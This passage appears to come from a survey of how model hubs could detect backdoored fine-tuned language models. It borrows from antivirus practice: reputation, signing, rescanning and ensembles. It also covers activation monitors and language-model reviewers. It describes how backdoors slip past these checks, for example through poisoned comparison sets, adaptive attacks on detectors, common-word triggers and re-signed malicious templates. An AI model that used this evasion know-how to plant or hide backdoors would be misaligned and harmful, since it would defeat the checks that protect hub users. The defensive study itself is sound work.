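Too much variety among the clean models used for comparison can hide a backdoor, however. On Lelle's main statistic, the clean adapters of ranks 8, 16 and 32 scored about 0.79, 1.04 and 1.27. All ten clean adapters pooled together have a standard deviation of about 0.18. The highest-scoring backdoored adapter of rank 16 scored 1.12, which is higher than every clean adapter of its rank but only half a standard deviation above the pooled mean.

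Setting separate thresholds for each type and rank avoids this, but it makes the groups smaller, and an upload with rare settings may have almost nothing to compare it with. The comparison models may not need to match the upload in every respect, since Khilar found that the clean fine-tunes need not have been trained on the same task as the suspect model.

Another problem is that some of these fine-tunes may be backdoored. Suppose backdoored models lie six standard deviations above the clean mean on some measurement, and the scanner flags anything more than three standard deviations above the mean of all the fine-tunes. If 1 percent of the fine-tunes are backdoored, they raise the mean and standard deviation slightly, so they are 5.1 standard deviations above the mean and the scanner still flags them. If 10 percent are backdoored, they are only 2.6 above, and the scanner misses them.

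The median is much harder to distort than the mean. If the scanner uses the median, and measures spread by the typical distance from it, the backdoored models stay about 5.1 standard deviations from it even at 10 percent. In 2009 Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues found a similar advantage in network security. Attackers could distort what a traffic detector learned as normal over several weeks of retraining, but they had much less effect on a version built on more robust statistics.

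Many models would need backdoors to make up ten percent of the normal models used for comparison, but one account can publish hundreds of nearly identical models. Counting each uploader only once would limit that account's influence, but it would help less if many honest uploaders had trained their models on the same poisoned dataset.

### Reputation systems

Antivirus companies also found a way to judge a file without examining its contents, using a reputation system based on how many computers have the file and which ones. *Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes one that Symantec built from reports by 47.8 million computers about 903 million files. Symantec assumed that good files tend to be on many computers and malware on few, often ones that already have a poor reputation.

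Each computer with a copy slightly raises or lowers the odds that the file is good. Under the paper's settings, a computer with a 90 percent chance of being good multiplies the odds by about 1.003. Four such computers would leave the odds almost even, while 1,000 would raise them to nearly 25 to 1. The system then uses the files' scores to update the computers' reputations and repeats the calculation.

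At a 1 percent false positive rate, Polonium caught 87.1 percent of the malware found on at least four computers. For files on two or three computers it caught only 48 percent, which Chau and colleagues considered too low to be useful. About 850 million of the 903 million files had appeared on only one computer. Polonium still improved on Symantec's other methods, raising the overall detection rate by 10 percentage points in a sample of live files that analysts checked by hand. Symantec kept collecting this kind of data, and *Guilt by Association* describes a later system that covered 119 million computers and 10.1 billion files.

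Rare files would be a problem for a hub too. Of the 2.9 million models that Erfan and colleagues counted, only 97,940 had more than 100 downloads. A hub also has less information than Symantec, whose software ran on users' computers. If a backdoor activates on someone's machine, the hub can't detect it. Download counts are weak evidence because people can inflate them, as someone may have done for the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. An uploader's record may be better evidence, but honest beginners have new accounts too.

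### What a signature proves

Reputation is more useful if nobody can publish under someone else's name, and code signing is partly meant to prevent that. *Sentry* (2025) explains that a publisher signs a model by computing a short fingerprint of its contents and signing the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes even one weight, the fingerprint changes and the check fails. Some companies also keep an allowlist, so their computers run only programs with an approved fingerprint or signer.

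The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, supports a standard for signing models in which the signature covers the fingerprints of all the files in a model's folder. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but that organisations running the models have to set up signature checking themselves.

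Publishers also often sign only some of the files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that people keep editing templates and configuration files after the weights are signed, so the signature doesn't protect those files. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack in that paper, but this practice is rare on open hubs. It wouldn't have stopped the November 2026 attack, in which an uploader replaced harmless chat templates with malicious ones, because the uploader could have signed the new files too.

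Attackers have often given malware valid signatures by stealing signing keys. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, used drivers signed with keys stolen from Realtek, a Taiwanese hardware company. After Verisign revoked Realtek's certificate in July 2010, researchers found another Stuxnet driver signed with a key from a second Taiwanese company, JMicron. In 2013 Bit9, which sold allowlisting software, disclosed that attackers had signed malware with its key. Bit9's software trusted that key, so the malware could run on customers' computers.

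Anyone can open an account on a model hub and sign a backdoored fine-tune with their own key, so an attacker doesn't need to steal anything. The valid signature shows who holds the key and that nobody has changed the files since signing, but not whether the model is safe. Signatures do help against impersonation. Software that required OpenAI's signature on OpenAI's models would have rejected the fake Privacy Filter.

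### Rebuilding a quantized copy

A signature on the original weights doesn't cover a compressed (quantized) copy. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that many people run quantized copies made by someone other than the original developer. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but they could sign a backdoored copy just as easily. To check that the copy is faithful, someone has to quantize the original again and compare the two fingerprints.

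Free-software developers already check ordinary programs by rebuilding them and comparing the files. More than 96 percent of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, produce identical files when rebuilt. By contrast, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, and none recorded all the settings needed to repeat the quantization exactly.

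The settings matter because computers can round the same calculation differently. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product first, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088, which is exact. Such differences can change the scale the software chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the bytes it stores.

In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the files in a common 4-bit format from the information in the model cards. When they supplied the rounding setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each matrix, seven of eight quantized files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors, and five of eight on ARM processors. A file from an older software release did not match. They also found one compiler setting that gave identical results on all the machines they tested,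 with almost no loss of quality, so publishers could make this check much easier by using it.

A close match is much weaker evidence than an exact one. Under the range of settings that Liu and Tsai tested, random changes to as many as 0.2 percent of the weights could pass for rounding differences, and a targeted edit evaded their statistical test. Even an exact match shows only that the copy is faithful to the original. If the original contains a backdoor, including one designed to appear only after quantization, the copy will still match.

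### Testing descent from a base model

Repeating a fine-tune is much harder than repeating a quantization, because it requires the training data and exact settings, which uploaders seldom publish. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that trainers keep a log of intermediate weights, so that a checker could repeat parts of the training. Other researchers later found ways to forge such logs. A hub can more easily test whether an upload descends from the base model its uploader names.

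The simplest test measures how far the weights have moved:

$$
r=\frac{\lVert W_{\text{upload}}-W_{\text{base}}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\text{base}}\rVert_F}
$$

If fine-tuning changes each weight by about 1 percent, the relative difference r between the original and fine-tuned matrices is about 0.01. For two unrelated matrices with entries of similar size, centred on zero, r is about √2, or 1.4. Re-ordering the neurons can make a model that was fine-tuned from its declared origin look unrelated to it, so Wang, Ma and colleagues compared products of matrices instead.

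*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Sally Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that calculate how likely a match is to arise by chance, which a similarity score alone doesn't show. One test shuffles the hidden units of one model many times and compares each version with the other model. If the two models were trained separately, the real order should match no better than a random one, so it has a one in 1,000 chance of matching better than all of 999 random orders. The tests correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of published models. Another version allows for units that someone has reordered.

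A hub could use such tests to fill in missing base-model declarations and correct wrong ones, so that its scanners subtract the right weights. A false declaration might justify a closer look, but many are probably honest mistakes, such as naming the chat version of a model instead of the original. Most backdoored fine-tunes would pass these tests, because they descend from the model they name.

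## Combined scanning designs for a model hub

A backdoored fine-tune can have a valid signature and a correctly declared base model, so a hub also needs checks that examine the model itself. Each of these checks has known gaps, a problem antivirus companies also face with programs and handle by combining checks. Researchers have tried several combinations on models, with mixed results.

### How antivirus services layer their checks

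Gashi, Sobesto and colleagues (2013) note in *A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes* that antivirus products use several components to detect malware. A typical service settles most cases with static checks, which take little compute, and runs only doubtful files in a sandbox. Human analysts look at the few that remain unclear. The service can also rescan files it passed earlier, once its operators learn about new malware, and its software can remove a malicious file from customers' computers.

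Suppose a hub copies the first two steps and receives 3,100 models a day, nearly all clean. A fast check catches 95 percent of tampered models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones, or about 155 a day. The hub then runs every flagged model through a slower check, which catches 90 percent of tampered models and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, only one or two clean models a day fail both. But together the checks catch only 85.5 percent of tampered models (0.95 × 0.90), fewer than either would catch alone.

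The hub could instead run both checks on every model and flag any that fails either one. It would then miss only 0.5 percent of tampered models but raise about 184 false alarms a day.

These figures change a lot if the two checks make the same mistakes. If the faster check also flags every clean model that the slower check would wrongly flag, the first arrangement produces 31 false alarms a day instead of one or two. Before combining two detectors, a hub would need to know how often they are wrong about the same models.

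### Many antivirus engines voting

VirusTotal runs dozens of malware detectors on the same file. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) tracked 14,423 Windows files that were new to the service, with 65 engines rescanning them every day for more than a year.

The engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times. In 68 percent of these changes, the verdict switched only briefly, usually for a day, and then changed back. Two thirds of all changes followed an update to the engine. In another 15 percent, the same version of an engine with the same update date gave a different verdict on the same file, and the team could not explain why.

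Most researchers who use VirusTotal count votes and call a file malicious if enough engines flag it. The number of votes required makes a large difference to how stable the result is:

| Votes required | Files whose overall verdict changed during the year |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

The share stayed below 10 percent for any requirement from 2 to 31 votes. Of 93 research papers that explained their method clearly, 50 required only one vote.

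A stable verdict can still be wrong. To test accuracy, Zhu and colleagues disguised known ransomware and harmless programs with two commercial tools that honest companies also use to protect their software. Some engines flagged many of the harmless programs. On these files, the team found it hard to get precision above 90 percent without missing half of the malware, even when they counted only nine engines that other researchers had considered trustworthy. On ordinary harmless programs, requiring between 2 and 15 engines to flag a file worked well.

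The votes are also less independent than they look. When the team compared the engines' verdicts over time, 16 of the 65 engines belonged to groups that behaved almost identically. One group was AVG and Avast, which have the same owner. A separate analysis of timing identified engines whose verdicts were very likely influenced by others. This doesn't prove copying, because two companies can learn about the same malware from a shared source, but ten votes may still represent far fewer than ten separate judgements.

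Other engines overlap little in what they flag. *An Analysis of Android Malware* found that no two engines on VirusTotal both flagged more than 52 percent of 2.47 million malicious Android apps. *Maat* (2020) notes that VirusTotal also adds and removes engines, so a fixed number of votes doesn't mean the same thing from year to year.

### What TrojAI gained by joining detectors

The closest equivalent for models comes from TrojAI, where several teams submitted detectors for the same set of models. Reese and colleagues explain the appeal of combining them with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If three detectors are each right with probability p and make independent mistakes, a majority of them is right with probability

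$$
p^3+3p^2(1-p).
$$

If three detectors are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. With enough independent detectors that are each better than guessing, the majority is almost always right. But if all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as one detector.

The evaluators first tried stacking, which trains a second classifier to combine all the detectors' scores into one. They trained it on one set of models and tested it on another from the same round. One version used a linear formula that can drop redundant detectors, and the other used a support vector machine, a more flexible classifier. On the models used for training, as expected, one of the two beat every individual detector in all nine rounds. On the new models, a stacked classifier came first in only five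 rounds. In the question-answering round, the best single detector had a cross-entropy of 0.40 (lower is better), compared with 0.48 and 0.70 for the two stacked versions. A score of 0.70 is slightly worse than the score from giving every model a 50 percent chance of having a backdoor.

For two rounds, the evaluators also tried random forests, which average the predictions of many small decision trees. These are the cross-entropies on new models, where lower is better:

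| What makes the prediction | Round 3: traffic signs | Round 6: product reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best single detector | 0.293 | 0.296 |
| Stacking, linear | 0.171 | 0.343 |
| Stacking, support vector machine | 0.232 | 0.337 |
| Random forest, detectors from the best single team | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Random forest, all detectors | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| Random forest, four or five selected detectors | 0.149 | 0.218 |

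In round 6, all the combined methods except the single-team and selected-detector forests used the same seven detectors. Stacking did worse than the best detector alone, while the forest did much better, so the gain depends heavily on how the scores are combined. In round 3, five detectors did as well as all 17, because most of the others were slightly different submissions from the same teams. The average correlation between two detectors' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across the nine rounds.

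The forests built from one team's detectors help separate the gain from adjusting the scores from the gain from having different teams. In round 3, the best single-team forest improved on the best detector's score, from 0.293 to 0.233, and adding the other teams' detectors lowered it to 0.148. Reese and colleagues conclude that having several teams was crucial to TrojAI's success. These results fit that conclusion, but the researchers tried the forests only on rounds 3 and 6, not on the two language rounds where stacking had done worst.

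A combined detector also needs labelled examples of its own. The round 3 forest was trained on 288 models and the round 6 forest on 480, in addition to those the teams had used to build their detectors. The new models came from the same round, so the results don't show whether a combination would work better than its member detectors on models trained with an unfamiliar method.

### Using the weights to decide what to monitor

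*Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan, also combines static and dynamic analysis. It uses the weight difference to find the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model most, then monitors those directions while the model runs.

They read two matrices in each layer, the attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix, because these write directly to the model's internal state. For each matrix, they take the 20 output directions with the largest singular values in ΔW. A model with 32 layers therefore has 1,280 directions to monitor. For every token, the monitor measures how closely the internal activity a lines up with each direction u:

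$$
\cos(a,u)=\frac{a\cdot u}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}
$$

Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8). Activity of (4, −3) is at right angles to u and scores 0, while activity of (3, 4) points the same way as u and scores 1. If ordinary conversations have always scored between −0.2 and 0.3, the monitor flags (3, 4). It then widens the normal range to include the new score. An operator would have to act on the first alarm, because a second use of the same trigger might not raise another.

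This rule gives a limit on false alarms that doesn't depend on what the conversations are about. If the monitor has seen n − 1 ordinary conversations, the chance that the next one sets a new highest or lowest score in a given direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most about

$$
\frac{2t}{n}.
$$

For 1,280 directions, that falls to 1 percent only after 256,000 conversations. The limit is probably too pessimistic, because one odd conversation is likely to be extreme in many directions.

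| How the backdoor was trained | Configurations | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations | False alarms on exam questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adapter (LoRA) | 5 | 67–100% | 0.20–0.42% | 0.20–0.39% |
| Full fine-tune | 3 | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% | 0.07–0.12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

Zhong and Raghunathan's summary gives a range of 93 to 100 percent, which excludes the weakest adapter. The monitor flagged 67 percent of that adapter's triggered conversations, and only 27 percent before the model began to answer. They suspect that the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations used to set the monitor's normal range. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with different words. A monitor like this may therefore be weakest against triggers that people often type.

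The false alarm rates are per conversation, so they can't be compared with a scanner's rate per upload. A false alarm during a conversation may also do less harm, because the software can subtract the part of the activity that lies along the suspicious direction and let the model continue, rather than refuse to answer. This had mixed results in tests on models trained to forget a subject.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method to audit published models. They ran a million conversations through three of them, collected the conversations with the most extreme scores in each direction, and had a language model summarise what those conversations had in common. One finding was that a Qwen model tended strongly to use emoji, which they confirmed by testing the model. Such an audit finds a backdoor only if one of the conversations contains the trigger.

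### A reviewer that knows what the model is for

Bulut gave a large language model, GPT-6 Astra, the one-page summary along with a description of what the fine-tune was supposed to change. The description addresses a problem most scanners ignore. If a company asked for a model that sends requests to its new domain, the change in the weights would look the same as an attacker's redirect.

Bulut tested this by showing the reviewer the same 47 backdoored full fine-tunes with different descriptions. The reviewer flagged 40 when the description said that the destination of requests should not change, one when it allowed the backdoor's exact redirect, and 42 when it allowed a redirect to some other domain.

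To find out how much the language model contributed, Bulut also wrote a script that looks for new words in the parts of the summary about web addresses. In a separate test, the language model read a different page, which lists how the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models differ on six ordinary tasks. A second, simpler script flags a model if the top entry on that page scores above a threshold:

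| Reader and evidence | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged, of 47 | Clean full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged, of 48 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Language model, weights | 40 | 7 of 320 | 0 |
| Word script, weights | 40 | 26 of 320 | – |
| Language model, outputs | 46 | 1 of 160 | 41 |
| Threshold script, outputs | 39 | 10 of 320 | 25 |

With the weight page, the language model raised fewer false alarms than the word script, but Bulut could not show that it was better overall. On a measure that also included the other descriptions and some deliberately confusing clean models, the language model scored 92.8 percent and the word script 88.8 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results seem to depend mostly on how the page is produced, but the choice of reader still matters, because a smaller open-weight model flagged nothing when it read the same pages.

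Flagging a model on evidence from either its outputs or its weights would have caught all 47 backdoored full fine-tunes. Seven were caught only from the outputs and one only from the weights. Adding the weight page to the output evidence would therefore have caught one more model, but it would also have falsely flagged about 2 percent of clean models. For adapters, the weight page would have added nothing.

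The method's scope is narrow. Bulut designed the page around redirects, and the reviewer caught most other redirects too. But it flagged only 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. It caught 2 of 16 examples of two new kinds of harmful change proposed by another language model. It also missed more redirects when they were rarer in the training data, catching 11 of 16 at a poisoning rate of 4 percent.

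Bulut assumes that the description is correct, which is reasonable for a company that ordered the fine-tune. On a public hub, the closest equivalent is the model card, which the uploader writes. An uploader who says only that the model "improves web requests" gives the reviewer very little to compare the change with. The uploader also controls the weights that the script uses to produce the page, and Bulut did not test whether someone could use them to influence the reviewer.

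### Filtering first and testing the rest

A scanner from the security company CrowdStrike comes closest to layering its checks as antivirus services do. As Bulut describes it, the scanner first translates the directions in an adapter's weights into words. It then runs only the models it has flagged and searches for a trigger. The first step could in principle help the second, because a trigger is much easier to find with some idea of the planted output.

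Layering could also save a lot of computing. If a static filter sent only 5 percent of uploads to Microsoft's trigger scanner, the scanner would generate about 79,000 texts a day in its first step instead of 1.6 million.

Several weight scanners are fast enough to be that filter. Pitzalis and colleagues timed three of them on the same test set. Z-PEFT took 13.6 minutes to extract its measurements and about a second to classify them, while PEFTGuard took 1.22 hours. The five-number detector took only 40 seconds, but when one attack was left out of training, it ranked adapters slightly worse than guessing. A hub that used it as a filter would save computing but lose most of its chance of finding that attack.

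A filter that has learned the wrong signs of a backdoor could do even worse. Z-PEFT, which mostly reversed the ranking of unfamiliar AdaLoRA adapters, would send the clean ones on for further tests and let the backdoored ones through.

### How the designs compare

The table sets out what the experiments establish about each design. Z-PEFT is included to show what a single static scanner offers.

| Design | Needs tampered examples? | Works on a new training method? | Works against an attacker who knows it? | Cost per upload | Who handles false alarms? |
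|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-PEFT alone | Yes | On three close relatives of LoRA, but not AdaLoRA | Untested | About 2 seconds | The hub |
| TrojAI ensembles | Yes, for the detectors and again for the combination | Untested | Untested | The cost of every detector in the ensemble | The hub |
| *Watch the Weights* | No | Worked on adapters, full fine-tunes and reinforcement learning | Untested | One analysis of ΔW, then a check on every token | Whoever runs the model |
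| Language model reading the weights | Only to design the page | Failed on adapters | Untested | 11.7 seconds and 8,500 tokens, plus making the page | Whoever knows the model's purpose |
| Language model reading the outputs | Only to design the page | Worked on full fine-tunes and most adapters | Untested | Twelve short runs, plus the review | Whoever knows the model's purpose |

The biggest gap, shown in the fourth column, is that none of the designs in the table has passed a test against deliberate attack. When researchers attacked two detectors this way, PEFTGuard and Khilar's trigger-naming method, both missed many backdoors that still worked. A hub that relied on any of these designs would not know how well it works against the most determined uploaders.

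The daily workload seems manageable. At 3,100 uploads a day, the language-model reviews would take about ten hours if run one after another and use 26 million input tokens. Preparing for each base model is harder. Bulut's weight page compares an upload with two sets of clean fine-tunes, one of 30 and one of 22, which used the same settings and the same kind of task as the models under review, but a hub receives fine-tunes for hundreds of tasks.

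False alarms would be a bigger problem. If the reviewer had the same error rate on a hub as in Bulut's test, it would wrongly flag about 68 models a day. Its written explanation might make each flagged model quicker to check, since an analyst could test whether the model really replaces one domain with another. Bulut did not try this with human analysts.

Language models might eventually take over some of the analysts' work too. Bulut cites a study in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect a suspect model's weights and run it. Astra flagged 73 percent and Opus 56 percent of 114 models in which researchers had planted backdoors by editing a few neurons. Of 103 public models that the researchers had not edited, Astra flagged one and Opus two. But Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so it raised almost no false alarms but also never cleared a model.

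### What a hub might borrow from antivirus practice

Rescanning is one antivirus practice that seems likely to carry over to model hubs, though researchers have not tested it on models. A hub keeps the files it publishes, so it can scan them again whenever it gets a better detector. At two seconds each, 76 machines could scan all 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face in about a day. This estimate uses the scan time for an adapter, and full-size models take longer.

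The VirusTotal results suggest that a hub should be cautious about acting on each new verdict. About four in five of the files that every engine passed on the first day later got at least one malicious verdict. When Zhu and colleagues required two engines to flag a file before counting it as malicious, the overall verdict changed for very few files. A hub that removed a model as soon as one detector changed its verdict would probably remove many clean models.

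Rescanning also achieves less on a hub than it does in antivirus software, which can delete a file from a customer's computer. A hub can only take down its own copy and warn people who have already downloaded the model.

The other practice worth borrowing is combining checks that examine different things. Some direct evidence from models supports this. Lelle's weight statistic failed on a larger base model where a behavioural test still worked. Petrowitsch and colleagues changed their whale backdoor in two ways and found that no single method caught both versions, though a weight method paired with an activation or output method would have caught either one.

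Human analysis is the part of malware detection that transfers least well to model weights. Weights contain no instructions to trace, so an analyst may never find a suspicious adapter's trigger and then has no good basis for removing or clearing the model. Adding automatic layers makes such cases less frequent but doesn't help analysts resolve the ones that remain.

### The case against adding layers

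Adding checks helps only if they fail on different models, and the published detectors often fail on the same ones. PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT process the weights quite differently, but both use the same attention matrices, and both got clean and backdoored adapters backwards when tested on AdaLoRA, an unfamiliar adapter type. Using the second detector to confirm the first would have made a hub more confident in wrong results.

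Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector in the first 12 rounds of TrojAI and looked for clean models that at least half of the teams had called backdoored. They found 126 among 1,730 clean models, about 7 percent, and in two rounds the share was 14 percent. Although the teams used a variety of methods, including some that ran the models, a simple majority vote would still have raised far too many false alarms for a hub. The evaluators suspected that many of these models had learned exploitable shortcuts by accident. If so, the detectors found real flaws in those models but misclassified them as tampering.

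Layered scanning can also make users less careful, because they may take a "scanned" badge to mean that a model is safe. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor and the scanner catches 95 percent of them. Among models with the badge, the share with a backdoor falls to about one in 200,000. If attackers learn to evade the scanner and it catches only 10 percent, the share is about one in 11,000, hardly better than with no scan. Users see the same badge in both cases, and it can make an attacker's model look safe if the model passes the scan.

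Hugging Face already shows the results of its file scans, which don't examine what a model has learned, so some users may be making this mistake now. Reese and colleagues recommend combining model checks with careful sourcing of data, checks on a model's origin, filtering while the model runs, and continued monitoring. A hub can do only some of these itself. A badge listing the hub's checks and their dates would at least let users see which checks were left to them.
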